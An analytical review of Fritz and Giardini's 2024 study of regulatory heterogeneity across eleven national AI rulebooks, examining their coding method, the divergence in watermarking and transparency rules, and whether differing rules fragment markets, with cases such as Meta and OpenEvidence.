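# Fritz and Giardini on the three layers of difference between national AI rules

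## What did Fritz and Giardini study, and how?

On 15 May 2024 Johannes Fritz and Tommaso Giardini published a working paper on national rules for artificial intelligence, "Emerging Contours of AI Governance and the Three Layers of Regulatory Heterogeneity". It compares eleven AI rulebooks from the United States, the European Union, China, South Korea, Canada, Brazil and Argentina. "Rulebook" here covers laws in force, bills that might never pass and government guidance.

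In an essay for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, Fritz and Giardini note that 47 governments have endorsed the AI Principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy economies. These governments have stated the same goals for AI, but their domestic rules differ. Their paper sets out to find where the differences arise.

The OECD first adopted its AI Principles in 2019, and they are not binding. In *Governments prioritise different OECD AI Principles*, Fritz and Giardini (2024) summarise the five principles: AI should promote inclusive growth, respect human rights and fairness, be transparent and explainable, be robust and safe, and come with accountability. They call the principles "high-level by design". A government can sign up to transparency without deciding whether companies must publish technical documents, answer users' requests for information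 or watermark synthetic images. It makes those choices later, when it drafts its domestic rules.

### The authors and the idea of regulatory heterogeneity

Fritz and Giardini both have a background in trade policy. In 2023, when they wrote an earlier essay on digital trade, Fritz was chief executive of the St. Gallen Endowment for Prosperity Through Trade, a Swiss organisation, and Giardini was associate director of its Digital Policy Alert (DPA). The DPA is a public record of policy changes that affect the digital economy. It logged over 2,500 changes between 2020 and 2022. By spring 2024 it had logged more than 600 on AI alone, though Fritz and Giardini's texts give both January 2021 and January 2023 as the start of that count.

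The concept in the working paper's title, regulatory heterogeneity, comes from the 2023 essay *Deterring Digital Trade Without Discrimination*. Evenett, Fritz and Giardini use the term for cases where governments pursue the same objective through different rules, without coordinating and without meaning to disadvantage foreign firms. They set aside policies that split the digital economy on purpose, such as a law that forces companies to store data inside the country, to look at this less obvious cause. Two countries may both want companies to report data breaches, for example, but set different deadlines. Both may ban illegal content but define illegality differently. A company that serves both markets then has two sets of rules to learn, even though neither government has discriminated against anyone.

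The absence of discrimination matters because trade law mostly targets discrimination. Evenett and colleagues argue that the main principles of the World Trade Organization can be used to strike down a rule that treats foreign services worse than domestic ones. Those principles offer little help when two even-handed rules differ. Evenett and colleagues also say they are not suggesting that all kinds of heterogeneity affect trade in the same way, a caution that readers of the later AI work can easily miss. Counting differences therefore doesn't, by itself, measure harm.

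### A paper with four companions

The working paper belongs to a series based on one body of coded text. On 30 April 2024, Fritz and Giardini released a handbook to their coding scheme and a first finding, on how governments rank the principles. A second finding, on the fields of law from which governments borrow, followed on 3 May. The working paper came out on 15 May, and a longer report, "The Anatomy of AI Rules", on 27 June.

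According to its abstract on the Digital Policy Alert (DPA) site (2024), the paper aims to map current AI rules and link them to the OECD principles, and to build a framework for judging where and how diverging rules might break up the global AI market. The companion pieces explain the coding. The DPA had used a similar approach in November 2023, when it compared the data governance rules of the G20 countries along 45 dimensions.

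The OECD updated its principles in May 2024, while the series was being published, and on 25 June the authors revised the handbook and both findings to match. The working paper came out between the update and the revision, so its figures may differ in some details from those in the current handbook and findings.

### From legal text to comparable data

Fritz and Giardini first chose eleven texts. They describe these as "comprehensive" in one summary and as the world's "most advanced" in another, *The Anatomy of AI Rules* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024). Neither summary gives the criteria for choosing them.

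Next, their team went through each rulebook paragraph by paragraph and tagged every provision using a shared taxonomy. The tags record who is regulated and what the rule requires. The taxonomy is needed because lawmakers in different legal traditions often give different names to the same duty, and terms in a young field are vague. Fritz and Giardini (2024), in *Handbook for the Mapping of AI Rules*, invoke the duck test, so two provisions that look and behave alike get the same tag, whatever the drafters called them.

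The third step assigns each type of requirement to one of the OECD principles. Requirements also belong to policy areas. Fritz and Giardini (2024) count ten of these in *Governments use different policy areas for each OECD AI Principle*, including data governance, consumer protection, content moderation and competition. The policy areas do not correspond one-to-one with the principles. Consumer protection rules, for instance, serve four of the five principles, while labour law serves only one.

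After the tagging, the team made three comparisons, which correspond to the three layers in the title (priority, requirement and scope). They calculated what share of each jurisdiction's requirements serves each principle, then looked at which requirements governments choose for the same principle, and finally read the matching provisions side by side.

A Chinese rule shows how this works. Providers of generative AI in China must prevent their systems from producing ethnically discriminatory content. Fritz and Giardini discuss this rule in ProMarket, but the coding that follows is an illustration and not a copy of their records:

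1. The coder tags the regulated party as a provider of generative AI.
2. The duty gets the tag "non-discrimination".
3. That tag belongs to consumer protection as a policy area, and it counts towards the principle of human rights and fairness.
4. A search for the same tag in the EU's AI Act brings up the ban on social scoring, meaning the rating of people by their behaviour or character, and a duty to avert bias in the training data of "high-risk" systems.

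All three provisions now share one label, though they require quite different things of a company. The Chinese rule covers what a system puts out, one EU rule bans a practice outright, and the other EU rule covers the data that go in. The shared label makes the provisions much easier to compare, but a researcher may forget how much they differ, so the last step returns to their wording.

### What the numbers count

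The size of the taxonomy varies from text to text. The ProMarket essay gives 70 requirements, the first finding "over 70", the second finding and the Anatomy report 74, and the handbook 80 "regulatory tools". The figure of 70 is probably rounded, and 80 is probably the full list of tags, of which 74 appeared in the rulebooks, but Fritz and Giardini do not confirm this. The safest exact figure is 74, because the second finding also reports how often governments applied those 74 requirements, a total of 744 times.

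Fritz and Giardini must have counted some requirements more than once within the same rulebook to reach their reported total of 744. They report that only three requirements appear in all seven jurisdictions and that over a third appear in just one or two. Two jurisdictions can account for at most six of the eleven rulebooks, and six jurisdictions for at most ten. If each requirement were counted at most once per rulebook, the total could therefore not exceed 643.

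When Fritz and Giardini write that a government devotes 30 or 40 percent of its requirements to a principle, the figure partly reflects how often the subject comes up in the text. A long statute that lists accountability duties separately for developers, importers and users of AI would score high on accountability. A short statute that imposed the same duties on all of them in a single clause would score lower, even though it required the same things. The percentages therefore show fairly well how much drafters wrote about each principle, but less well how strict the rules are.

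Assigning requirements to principles also takes judgement. Fritz and Giardini count human oversight of AI systems as a fairness measure, for example. Another team might reasonably have put it under safety or accountability, and the EU's profile would then look different even though the law is the same.

### The eleven rulebooks

Fritz and Giardini's summaries list the seven jurisdictions but not the titles of the eleven texts. Nine of the texts can be inferred from the ProMarket essay, which mentions three Chinese regulations, the EU's AI Act, a US executive order and legislative proposals in Argentina, Brazil, Canada and South Korea. The evidence for the tenth is weaker. In the post *GPT-4o*, the blogger Pascal shared a ChatGPT summary of the Anatomy report. The summary refers several times to a US "Bill of Rights", which is almost certainly the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of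 Rights. The eleventh text is uncertain.

Titles and legal status come mainly from three surveys: the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *Global AI laws overview*, compiled in June 2024; CADE's *Overview of AI policy in 15 jurisdictions*, used for China; and the law firm Hogan Lovells' tracker, *United States of America*.

| Jurisdiction | Rulebook | Status in mid-May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Bill 2505-D-2023 (probably the text coded) | Draft |
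| Brazil | AI Bill 2338/2023 | Draft |
| Canada | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of Bill C-27 | Draft |
| China | Provisions on algorithmic recommendations (2021) | In force |
| China | Provisions on deep synthesis, or AI-generated media (2022) | In force |
| China | Interim measures on generative AI (2023) | In force |
| European Union | AI Act | Through Parliament, awaiting the Council's final vote |
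| South Korea | Bill on Fostering the AI Industry and Securing Trustworthy AI | Draft |
| United States | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | In force, directed mainly at federal agencies |
| United States | Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022) | Non-binding guidance |

Only four of these ten texts had legal force when the working paper appeared, and three of those were Chinese. The published percentages do not separate binding from non-binding text, so comparing China with Brazil in this dataset means comparing existing requirements with rules still under debate.

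The sample is also small. More than 37 countries have proposed AI-related legal frameworks, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *How Leaders in the Global South Can Devise AI Regulation*, and Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2025) later examined more than 40 regulatory documents in *Global AI Governance Overview*. Both identifiable American texts are federal, whereas Addleshaw Goddard counted over 40 draft laws in more than 20 US states. In the selection's defence, other researchers have chosen much the same texts. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), which presents a separate taxonomy built with the help of interviews, covers the EU, the United States, Canada, China and Brazil.

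A more serious problem is that many of AI companies' duties come from older laws on privacy, cybersecurity or consumer rights, rather than from dedicated AI rulebooks. A country with a strong privacy statute has less reason to repeat its contents in an AI bill, so the coding would show a gap where companies have a real obligation. Fritz and Giardini acknowledge this overlap, noting that Brazil and the EU are adding AI incident reports to existing duties under cybersecurity and data protection law. Still, their dataset describes only the differences between AI rulebooks, not all the differences in the law on AI.

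### What became of the texts

Most of the rulebooks have changed status since 2024. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, though Hogan Lovells note that federal agencies had already carried out most of it by then. Canada's bill died the same month, when the government ended the parliamentary session. The figures for these two countries therefore describe texts that are not in force.

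South Korea, by contrast, finalised its AI Framework Act in January 2025, with stronger transparency and safety requirements alongside support for research, according to the *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker highlights and takeaways* from IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals. The act has applied since January 2026. Its wording may differ from the bill that Fritz and Giardini coded, so the Korean figures would need a fresh count.

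The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and lawmakers soon began to amend it. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* (2026) follows a package of simplifications through March 2026, when the Council and then Parliament settled their positions and opened negotiations on a joint text. Both restored some obligations that the package would have cut, and both added a ban aimed at non-consensual AI-generated intimate images. These changes will also shift the EU's profile in the study, because its coding covers prohibitions and duties.

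Brazil's Senate passed its bill in December 2024. Resemble AI's *Deepfake laws around the world*, a software vendor's tracker, lists the bill as awaiting a vote in the Chamber of Deputies. It is less clear what happened to Argentina's bill after mid-2024. China has kept its regulations and added to them. Since 2025, platforms there have had to put two labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, one that people can see and one that machines can read.

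## At which three layers do the rules diverge?

Fritz and Giardini sort the differences among the eleven rulebooks into three layers. Governments give different weight to the OECD principles (priority), choose different legal tools to pursue the same principle (requirement), and draft the same tool differently (scope).

### Priority

Here, a principle's priority is the share of a jurisdiction's requirements that serve it. Most of the shares below come from Fritz and Giardini's first finding, and the EU's fairness figure comes from their piece in ProMarket. The transparency figures for China, the EU and the United States come from *Two AI Transparency Concerns that Governments Should Align On* (Giardini, Fischer and Fritz, 2024). A dash means that these texts give no figure.

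| Principle | EU | United States | China | Argentina, Brazil, Canada, South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | over 40% | over 30% | – | – |
| Human rights and fairness | 15% | – | over 30% | – |
| Robustness and safety | about 20% | about 20% | about 20% | about 20% |
| Transparency | 15% | under 10% | 15% | 25% or more |
| Inclusive growth | – | slightly over 10% | – | – |

Subtracting the four available American figures from 100 percent leaves roughly 30 percent for fairness, whose figure is missing. This fits Fritz and Giardini's second finding, that China and the United States are the governments that stress fairness most.

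At this layer, the rules diverge on fairness and transparency but hardly on safety. Fairness makes up at least twice as large a share of the requirements in China as in the EU. Transparency makes up a quarter of the requirements in the four smaller economies but less than a tenth in the United States. Safety makes up about a fifth everywhere.

The ranking also depends on where the coders file each requirement. In May 2024 the OECD moved its text on risk management from the safety principle to the accountability principle, and the coders followed. Giardini and Fritz (2024), in *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles*, explain that they reassigned the requirements on assessing, disclosing, managing, monitoring and notifying risks. Accountability's overall share rose by 8 percentage points to 32 percent, and by 16 points in Canada and the United States. Safety lost 7 points overall and 19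 in Canada. (They write "percent", but the gains and losses only balance as points.)

No government had changed its rules. Working backwards from the current figures puts accountability at 24 percent and safety at about 27 under the old matching, so safety would have ranked slightly higher. The American accountability figure would have been around half its present size. Fritz and Giardini's conclusion that accountability is a universally shared priority therefore depends a good deal on how the OECD rearranged its own text. The EU's emphasis on accountability depends less on that change, because its share rose by less than 16 points and must already have been about a quarter or more.

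### Requirement

Governments that agree on a principle still have to choose legal tools for it, which they draw from ten policy areas. Two of these, "regulatory compliance and transparency" and "design and testing standards", account for over half of the requirements Fritz and Giardini counted. Governments use six policy areas for fairness, a different mix of six for safety, and only three for transparency. To make AI fairer, one government may write data protection duties while another relies on consumer law.

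Three of the study's 74 requirements appear in all seven jurisdictions: data protection, non-discrimination and the disclosure of technical documentation. Over a third appear in only one or two.

That leaves a large middle group. Over a third of the 74 requirements, or at least 25, appear in only one or two jurisdictions. Three more are universal, so at most 46, or 62 percent, appear in three to six. Fritz and Giardini do not break this group down in their summaries, and the published figures are compatible with very different levels of overlap. If the 46 appeared in six jurisdictions each and the rare requirements in two, the average requirement would appear in 4.7 of the seven jurisdictions, which many people would call convergence. If the 46 appeared in three each and the rare ones in one, the average would be 2.5.

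The transparency rules offer a partial look at the middle group. Giardini and colleagues report which jurisdictions use each of five requirements:

| Requirement | Jurisdictions | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing technical information about the system | All seven | 7 |
| Disclosing that an AI system is in use | Brazil, China, EU, South Korea, US | 5 |
| Right to information on how the system works | Argentina, Brazil, EU, South Korea, US | 5 |
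| Right to know that an AI system is in use | Brazil, EU, South Korea, US | 4 |
| Watermarking | China, EU, US | 3 |

Four of the five transparency requirements appear in more than half of the jurisdictions. That is more overlap than one would expect from the headline figures, but Giardini and colleagues picked the most common requirements and left out the rare ones. Giardini and Fischer (2024), in *AI Transparency and Explainability*, call the same material a patchwork, which describes the watermarking row better than the others.

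### Scope

Even where two governments use the same requirement, they may differ on whom it binds, what it covers and what it demands. Watermarking rules differ on all three. In the Chinese regulations in the 2024 sample, providers must add a mark that doesn't interfere with viewing the content. Stricter rules on the mark's visibility and position apply where the content could confuse the public.

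In the EU, providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format so that software can detect it. Deployers, the people or organisations that use a system, must disclose deep fakes and AI-generated texts that inform the public on matters of public interest. The US executive order placed no watermarking duty on companies. It only called for the commerce secretary and the White House budget office to prepare a report and guidelines covering the subject.

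Giardini and colleagues define watermarking as adding a visible label or disclaimer to AI output. The EU's rule for providers does not fit that definition because it requires a machine-readable mark, which may be invisible to a person. A caption on the screen could therefore satisfy the Chinese rule but fail the European one. A company could apply both marks, so the rules do not contradict each other. The consequences of ignoring them also differ. In the EU, fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of global annual turnover, according to *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025).

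CEPA, a think tank in Washington, compares three of the newer rules, which have added further variants. California requires large providers to offer detection tools and to embed information about origin in images, video and audio, but not in text. China's rule on visible and hidden labels also covers text. South Korea requires clear labels for deepfakes and lets providers choose between watermarks, pop-ups and interface notices for everything else.

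China also places duties on the platforms that distribute content. Under its *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, the wording of a platform's notice depends on the evidence. If the file's metadata contains no verified hidden label but the user declares the content synthetic, the platform must warn that it might be synthetic. If the user declares nothing but the platform detects traces of AI generation, it must treat the content as suspected synthetic content.

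The other transparency requirements differ in scope in much the same way. Brazil's bill requires technical disclosure for all AI systems but requires little detail and sets no format. The EU requires it only for high-risk systems and general-purpose models, but lists what companies must disclose and sends the information to a public registry. It is hard to call either rule stricter, because a company with a low-risk product would have to make a disclosure only in Brazil, while the maker of a high-risk product would face much more work in the EU.

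Brazil's bill gives everyone affected by AI the right to know that an AI system is in use, while South Korea's gives that right only to users of high-risk services or products. In the EU, the right applies to systems that interact directly with people. Only the EU makes exceptions, such as for criminal investigations or where the use of AI is obvious.

### China and the EU on fairness

Fritz and Giardini compare China and the EU at all three layers. On priority, fairness makes up more than 30 percent of China's requirements and 15 percent of the EU's, where accountability dominates. On requirements, both impose non-discrimination and data protection duties, but China adds content moderation (rules on what an AI system may output) and the EU adds human oversight.

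The non-discrimination rules differ in scope. China has a rule on ethnically discriminatory content and requires providers of recommendation algorithms to prevent price discrimination. The EU bans social scoring, has a rule on biased training data, and requires continuous monitoring of high-risk systems for discrimination.

The contrast in scope is concrete, and anyone can check it against the legal texts. The contrast in priority is harder to interpret, because this coding counts content moderation towards fairness. *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, the 2025 taxonomy of AI regulation, describes China's AI regulations as focused on national security and online information control. Part of China's high fairness score may therefore come from rules that a European reader would call censorship. The fairness principle has been called "Respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values"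 since May 2024, a name that fits such rules even less well.

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compare the United States, the EU and China through semantic network analysis, which maps how terms connect in texts. They argue that the three share a vocabulary of safety, risk and accountability, but that their frameworks remain "mutually unintelligible" because each understands AI differently as an object of governance. In their view, the choice of legal instruments alone cannot explain the divergence. If they are right, the concept of regulatory heterogeneity fits China and the EU poorly, because it applies to governments that pursue the same objective by different means.

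### Three layers or four?

Fritz and Giardini do not always define the three layers the same way. In their text of 30 April 2024, the layers are principles, requirements, and granular differences within a requirement. In their text of 3 May, policy areas are the second layer and requirements the third, which leaves no layer for scope. The ProMarket essay includes policy areas in the second layer. The Anatomy report of June omits policy areas from its description of the layers and returns to requirements and granular differences.

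The rules diverge at four levels rather than three: principle, policy area, requirement and wording. The May text cites the finding that over a third of requirements appear in only one or two jurisdictions as evidence for its third layer, while the June report cites it for its second. The June version is more useful because a company has to comply with requirements and their wording, and whether a duty to avoid bias belongs to consumer protection or to data governance makes little practical difference to it.

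### What a count of requirements measures

A principle can make up a large share of a government's requirements even if the government uses few tools to pursue it. The American texts contain all five transparency requirements in the table above, yet transparency makes up less than 10 percent of American requirements. Canada's bill contains one of the five and Argentina's two, but both countries belong to the group with a share of at least 25 percent. That percentage may be a pooled figure for the group, and the five requirements do not cover all of transparency, but the mismatch is still large. This is probably because a government that adds many requirements about risk lowers transparency's share without removing any transparency requirements.

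China and the United States contribute three rulebooks each, and every other jurisdiction contributes one, so those two governments have more chances to include any given requirement. The eleventh rulebook, according to the list in Giardini and colleagues, is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. None of the three American texts directly places binding obligations on companies, so the requirements counted as appearing in all seven jurisdictions include duties that American firms were free to ignore.

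Finer categories also produce more divergence. Fritz and Giardini note that within data protection, some governments grant rights to the people whose data companies use, while others focus on data security. Within non-discrimination, some allow people to contest discriminatory output, while others prohibit discriminatory systems. If the taxonomy had split each of these requirements in two, the number of universal requirements might have fallen from three to one. Broader categories produce less divergence. A single category for telling people that AI is involved would combine watermarking, notices of use and the right to know, and it would appear in five jurisdictions, whereas watermarking alone appears in three.

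Any scheme of nested categories tends to show agreement in its broad categories and disagreement in its narrow ones. Judging whether AI rules diverge unusually would require a baseline, such as the privacy or cybersecurity laws of the same seven jurisdictions, coded at the same level of detail. The DPA's earlier comparison of G20 data rules might supply one, if its 45 dimensions could be matched to the AI taxonomy. Without a baseline, it is hard to tell whether "over a third" is high or low. The side-by-side readings of watermarking and disclosure rules don't have this problem, because they describe differences in duties that exist however the rules are categorized.

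### Later comparisons

A later paper, *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, measures some of what counts of requirements leave out. It applies eleven metrics to five jurisdictions, including whether a text has become law, who enforces it and what sanctions are available. A count gives a Brazilian duty and a Chinese duty the same weight, but their enforcement differs widely. China's internet regulator has sweeping powers, whereas it was unclear whether Brazil's enforcement authority would be able to penalise companies at all.

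The 2025 taxonomy also groups countries differently from the transparency shares, which separate Brazil and Canada from the EU. The taxonomy puts all three together because they favour broad frameworks whose obligations increase with an AI system's risk or impact. The United States relies more on rules for particular sectors, and China falls in between. Brazil's drafters drew inspiration from the EU's risk-based model, a resemblance that the percentages obscure. The taxonomy thus supports the claim that national rules differ, but it also shows that some countries take similar approaches.

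OECD researchers found more agreement. Sarliève, Drummond and colleagues (2025), in *A mapping tool for digital regulatory frameworks*, applied a common framework to thirteen whole-of-government efforts to regulate AI. The OECD's *Regulating for the future* summarises results from an initial set of fourteen proposals. Governments define the problem in similar ways and take similar approaches, using prescriptive rules for high-risk AI and principles and voluntary measures for the rest. Enforcement tends to involve both public and private bodies, with companies managing much of the risk internally.

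This is compatible with the divergence Fritz and Giardini describe, since two governments can both regulate by risk and still disagree about which systems are high-risk or what their makers owe the public. But it weakens any reading in which governments agree only on slogans. The OECD built its framework partly from its own standards, which may make similarities easier to find.

Kyrychenko and colleagues likewise found both overlapping controls and requirements specific to one jurisdiction. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which covers countries below the top rank of AI powers, comes closest to the three-layer pattern. Almost all of these jurisdictions address the same four functions in similar terms, and they borrow from the same few international sources. They differ in legal force, the functions they actually build and how they decide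 which models to cover. A quarter of the instruments apply to a single sector, such as finance or the courts.

Seventeen of the twenty define the models they regulate, and fifteen of those use a written description or the kind of content a model produces. Even so, a provider cannot use one test to determine whether its model is covered in all of these markets.

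## Does divergence split markets and defeat shared goals?

Fritz and Giardini warn that differing AI rules could break up the global market. Their argument has five steps:

1. National rules differ even where governments want the same things.
2. A company that operates in several countries has to pay for compliance in each.
3. Where compliance costs more than a market is worth, some companies leave or never enter.
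4. Small companies suffer most because they have the least money and staff for compliance.
5. Consumers and businesses in the abandoned countries lose a useful technology, only large companies can still operate worldwide, and competition and innovation decline.

Fritz and Giardini claim that uncoordinated regulation holds back innovation, not that regulation in itself does. They expect the losses to build up over time, which makes the last step hard to test so soon. The third step is easier to check, because companies often announce that they are withholding a product and say why.

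### The economics behind the warning

Evenett, Fritz and Giardini developed this reasoning in a 2023 essay on digital trade before applying it to AI. They argued that rules can drive companies out of a country even if nobody designed them to divide markets, and that digital companies can leave more cheaply than traditional ones. They described three ways that such rules can drive companies out.

One problem Fritz and Giardini raise is the cost of compliance, for which they cite official estimates for Britain's Online Safety Bill, then still a proposal. The estimates put the cost of the new duties at 7.5 percent of turnover for the companies with the highest reach and risk, and 1.9 percent for other platforms. But they cover content moderation rather than AI, and the cost of one law rather than the extra cost of having several different ones. If ten countries passed the same law, a platform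 could reuse much of its work. The estimated burden is also about four times as heavy for the companies with the widest reach, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that small companies suffer most.

A rule can also threaten the way a company makes money. Providers of virtual private networks, which hide users' internet traffic, announced they would shut down their servers in India because of new cybersecurity rules.

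Lastly, companies may be unsure what the law means. After a ruling by the EU's top court left the legal status of data transfers to the United States unclear, Meta threatened to leave the EU, and Microsoft created a separate "EU Data Boundary".

Only compliance costs clearly grow because rules differ between countries. A rule that makes a business model unworkable would do as much damage if every country adopted it, and a vague law would be just as vague. Coordination would help companies facing such rules only if governments agreed on milder or clearer ones.

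### From higher costs to leaving a market

A fixed compliance cost can keep a small company out of foreign markets. Suppose that complying with each country's AI rules costs any company €200,000 a year. A small company earns €500,000 a year at home before compliance costs, and could earn €150,000 in each of four foreign markets. It would lose €50,000 a year in each foreign market, so it sells only at home. A large company that earns €20 million in each market spends 1 percent of that on compliance and sells in all five.

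If the small company can instead reuse half of its compliance work abroad, each foreign market costs it €100,000 and leaves a profit of €50,000. All four are then worth entering, even though the rules still differ. Whether real AI rules resemble the first version or the second depends on how much they overlap in practice, which can't be determined by counting requirements.

No published estimate appears to isolate what divergence between AI laws costs companies. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026) restates the argument that large companies can cope while mid-sized ones must limit where they operate or accept legal risk, but it gives no cost figures. The EU has reported that the AI Act places an economic burden on AI start-ups, according to FII Institute's *Politics Is Local, but AI Is Everywhere* (2026), but that burden comes from one law and would exist even if no other country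 regulated AI. The same op-ed notes a counterargument from Bruegel, a European think tank, that Europe's decline in research and development began decades ago.

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation*, model a company's response to a country's rules as a game in which it can comply, withdraw, or move the regulated activity to a country with lighter rules while still serving its old customers. Google did the last of these with Google Books, scanning the books in the United States, where the fair-use defence protected it, and making the service available in Europe. Lancieri and colleagues think such evasion is fairly rare, partly because governments can extend their laws to activities abroad.

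A company can also build one product to the strictest standard and sell it everywhere. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, notes that companies such as Apple and Google adopted the standards of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, worldwide. This is one form of the "Brussels effect", the spread of EU standards beyond the EU. It would undercut the second step of Fritz and Giardini's argument, since a company would mostly pay for compliance once. But Crum doubts that the AI Act will have the same influence. AI rules also don't always have a strictest version, as with the Chinese and European watermarking rules, so a company may have to combine several countries' requirements.

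### What happened to the withheld products?

Fritz and Giardini cited decisions by Meta, OpenAI and Apple as evidence that the market was already splitting in 2024. Most of these decisions had little to do with AI rules.

| Decision | Stated reason | Area of law | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta delays its AI assistant in the EU | A regulator's request to delay training on users' posts | Data protection | Launched from March 2025 |
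| Meta withholds multimodal Llama models from EU customers | "Unpredictable" regulation | Data protection | Restriction continued with Llama 4 |
| Apple withholds AI features in the EU | Digital Markets Act | Competition | Launched on iPhones in 2025 |
| Apple removes generative AI apps from its Chinese App Store | New Chinese rules | AI | Unclear |
| OpenAI leaves China | None in Fritz and Giardini's account | Unclear | Unclear |

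Meta's assistant is the best documented of these cases. The Irish Data Protection Commission had asked Meta to delay training its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts. In *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way*, Fratta (2024), a director in Meta's privacy policy team, wrote that without this local data Europeans would get "a second-rate experience", so Meta could not launch the assistant in Europe for the time being.

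Nine months later, Meta began to release its AI assistant in 41 European countries, starting with a chat function in six languages (Meta, *Europe, Meet Your Newest Assistant*, 2025). Yet it had still not trained the underlying model on its own data from EU users, according to Maginative's *Meta's AI Assistant Expands to 41 European Countries with Limited Capabilities*. A launch had therefore been possible without European training data, but Meta had at first preferred to wait rather than offer a weaker product.

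The pause on training also helped the regulators obtain safeguards from Meta. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists the changes that Meta made before it planned to start training on 27 May 2025, including a simpler objection form, a longer notice period and measures to remove identifying details from the data. These safeguards are a benefit of regulation to weigh against the delay.

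Meta's decision on its multimodal models, which handle images, audio and video as well as text, raises a problem for the focus on legal texts. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that Meta's concern was the GDPR, not the AI Act. Britain has a nearly identical data protection law, but Meta planned a release there because it saw less uncertainty. A Meta representative said that European regulators were taking much longer than regulators elsewhere to interpret existing law. Comparing the two laws at all three layers would have shown almost no divergence, yet Meta treated the two markets differently. How quickly and clearly a regulator applies a law can evidently matter more to a company than what the law says.

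The restriction is also narrower than a full exit. The Llama 4 licence excludes companies and individuals based in the EU but not end users, according to The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama 4 models*. Meta says in its guidance for developers that companies based outside the EU may sell products there that contain the restricted models. European consumers can still use these products, but European developers must compete against foreign companies that have a tool they lack. This harms competition but doesn't create an isolated regional market.

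Fritz and Giardini themselves attribute Apple's decision in the EU to antitrust regulation. *Meta restricts multimodal models in the European Union due to privacy concerns*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also reports that Apple pointed to the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. Only the removal of apps in China is clearly linked to rules on AI. Fritz and Giardini do not connect OpenAI's departure from China to any particular rule, and political tension between the United States and China could explain it just as well.

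Meta has since brought a product to Europe faster. It launched Muse, an AI agent that can manage email and make bookings, in the United States on 8 September 2026 and in Britain in November, according to iTouch.hu's *Meta Muse AI ügynök elérhető az EU-ban* (2026). Muse reached the EU on 7 December, according to Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026). EU users waited three months after the US launch, compared with more than a year for the earlier assistant. One company's products can't establish a trend, but a shorter wait is not what one would expect if the EU market were closing itself off.

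### An exit that names the AI Act

A withdrawal in 2026 fits Fritz and Giardini's argument better. In April, the American company OpenEvidence, whose app answers doctors' clinical questions, cut off access in the EU and Britain. In its notice, reproduced in the article *OpenEvidence*, the company blamed "mounting regulatory uncertainty" and named the AI Act among other rules.

OpenEvidence is not a small company, however. According to a Reuters report cited by the vendor iatroX, it was valued at $12 billion and over 40 percent of American physicians used it daily. Presumably the company could have paid for compliance but judged that the legal risk outweighed what it would earn. In its notice, the company also complains of uncertainty, not of having to satisfy several sets of rules.

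OpenEvidence withdrew from Britain as well as the EU, although the AI Act does not apply in Britain. Telecare Aware's *OpenEvidence app access terminated in the UK and EU* suggests that the company left both markets because British guidance had so far followed the EU's approach. If so, the similarity between the two regimes widened the withdrawal. Governments that coordinate around a rule companies find too risky could lose more suppliers than if each country set its own rules.

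To ease the pressure, the EU's Council and Parliament provisionally agreed in May 2026 to extend the deadlines for high-risk systems and to align the AI Act better with sector-specific laws, according to the FII Institute. Clearer links between the AI Act and medical law might help a company like OpenEvidence more than extra time would.

### Do differing rules defeat their own purpose?

Fritz and Giardini also argue that divergence undermines governments' shared goals. Their first example is incident notification. Governments want to hear quickly when an AI system causes harm, such as when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, so that someone can limit the damage. But their rules differ on how soon a company must report, what the report must include and who must receive it. A company handling an emergency then spends time on paperwork instead of fixing the problem.

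Evidence from cybersecurity partly supports this. Digital Watch's *OECD warns on cybersecurity regulation fragmentation* summarises an OECD paper that links diverging rules to duplicated reporting, higher costs and weaker cooperation across borders. The OECD also expects smaller companies to struggle most.

Much of the duplication arises within countries, though, because AI notices come on top of notices under cybersecurity and data protection law. In a hypothetical case, a failure that affects users in both Brazil and the EU requires a company to send three notices in each, or six in total. If Brazil and the EU agreed on a single AI notice, the company would still have to send five. If each instead accepted one notice for all three laws, the company would send two, even if Brazil's form were completely different from the EU's. In this example, governments could remove most of the burden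 without any international agreement.

The other example is disclosure of AI use. Transparency rules often apply only in certain contexts, such as deepfakes or high-risk systems, and most users do not know which. Fritz and Giardini argue that people get used to being told about AI in the contexts their own government regulates, and become less able to spot it where no rule requires disclosure. People who follow media from several countries find it even harder to tell when AI is involved, because each country has different rules.

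Fritz and Giardini offer no user research to support this prediction about behaviour. A single worldwide rule that covered only deepfakes could create the same false sense of security. Divergence adds confusion about which contexts the rules cover, mainly for people who use foreign media. Weak enforcement may be a bigger problem. The newsletter techieray, which tracks AI regulation, finds that the world has converged on rules for synthetic media but not on enforcing them. If companies ignore a labelling rule, users will draw the wrong conclusion from a missing label even if governments have aligned the wording.

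### The case for different rules

Some writers accept divergence as normal. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* calls it "not a failure" and predicts that the companies that learn to navigate incompatible rules will shape AI's future. This is reasonable advice for a large company, but it does little for the small company in the invented example. That company understands the foreign rules but can't earn enough to cover the cost of following them.

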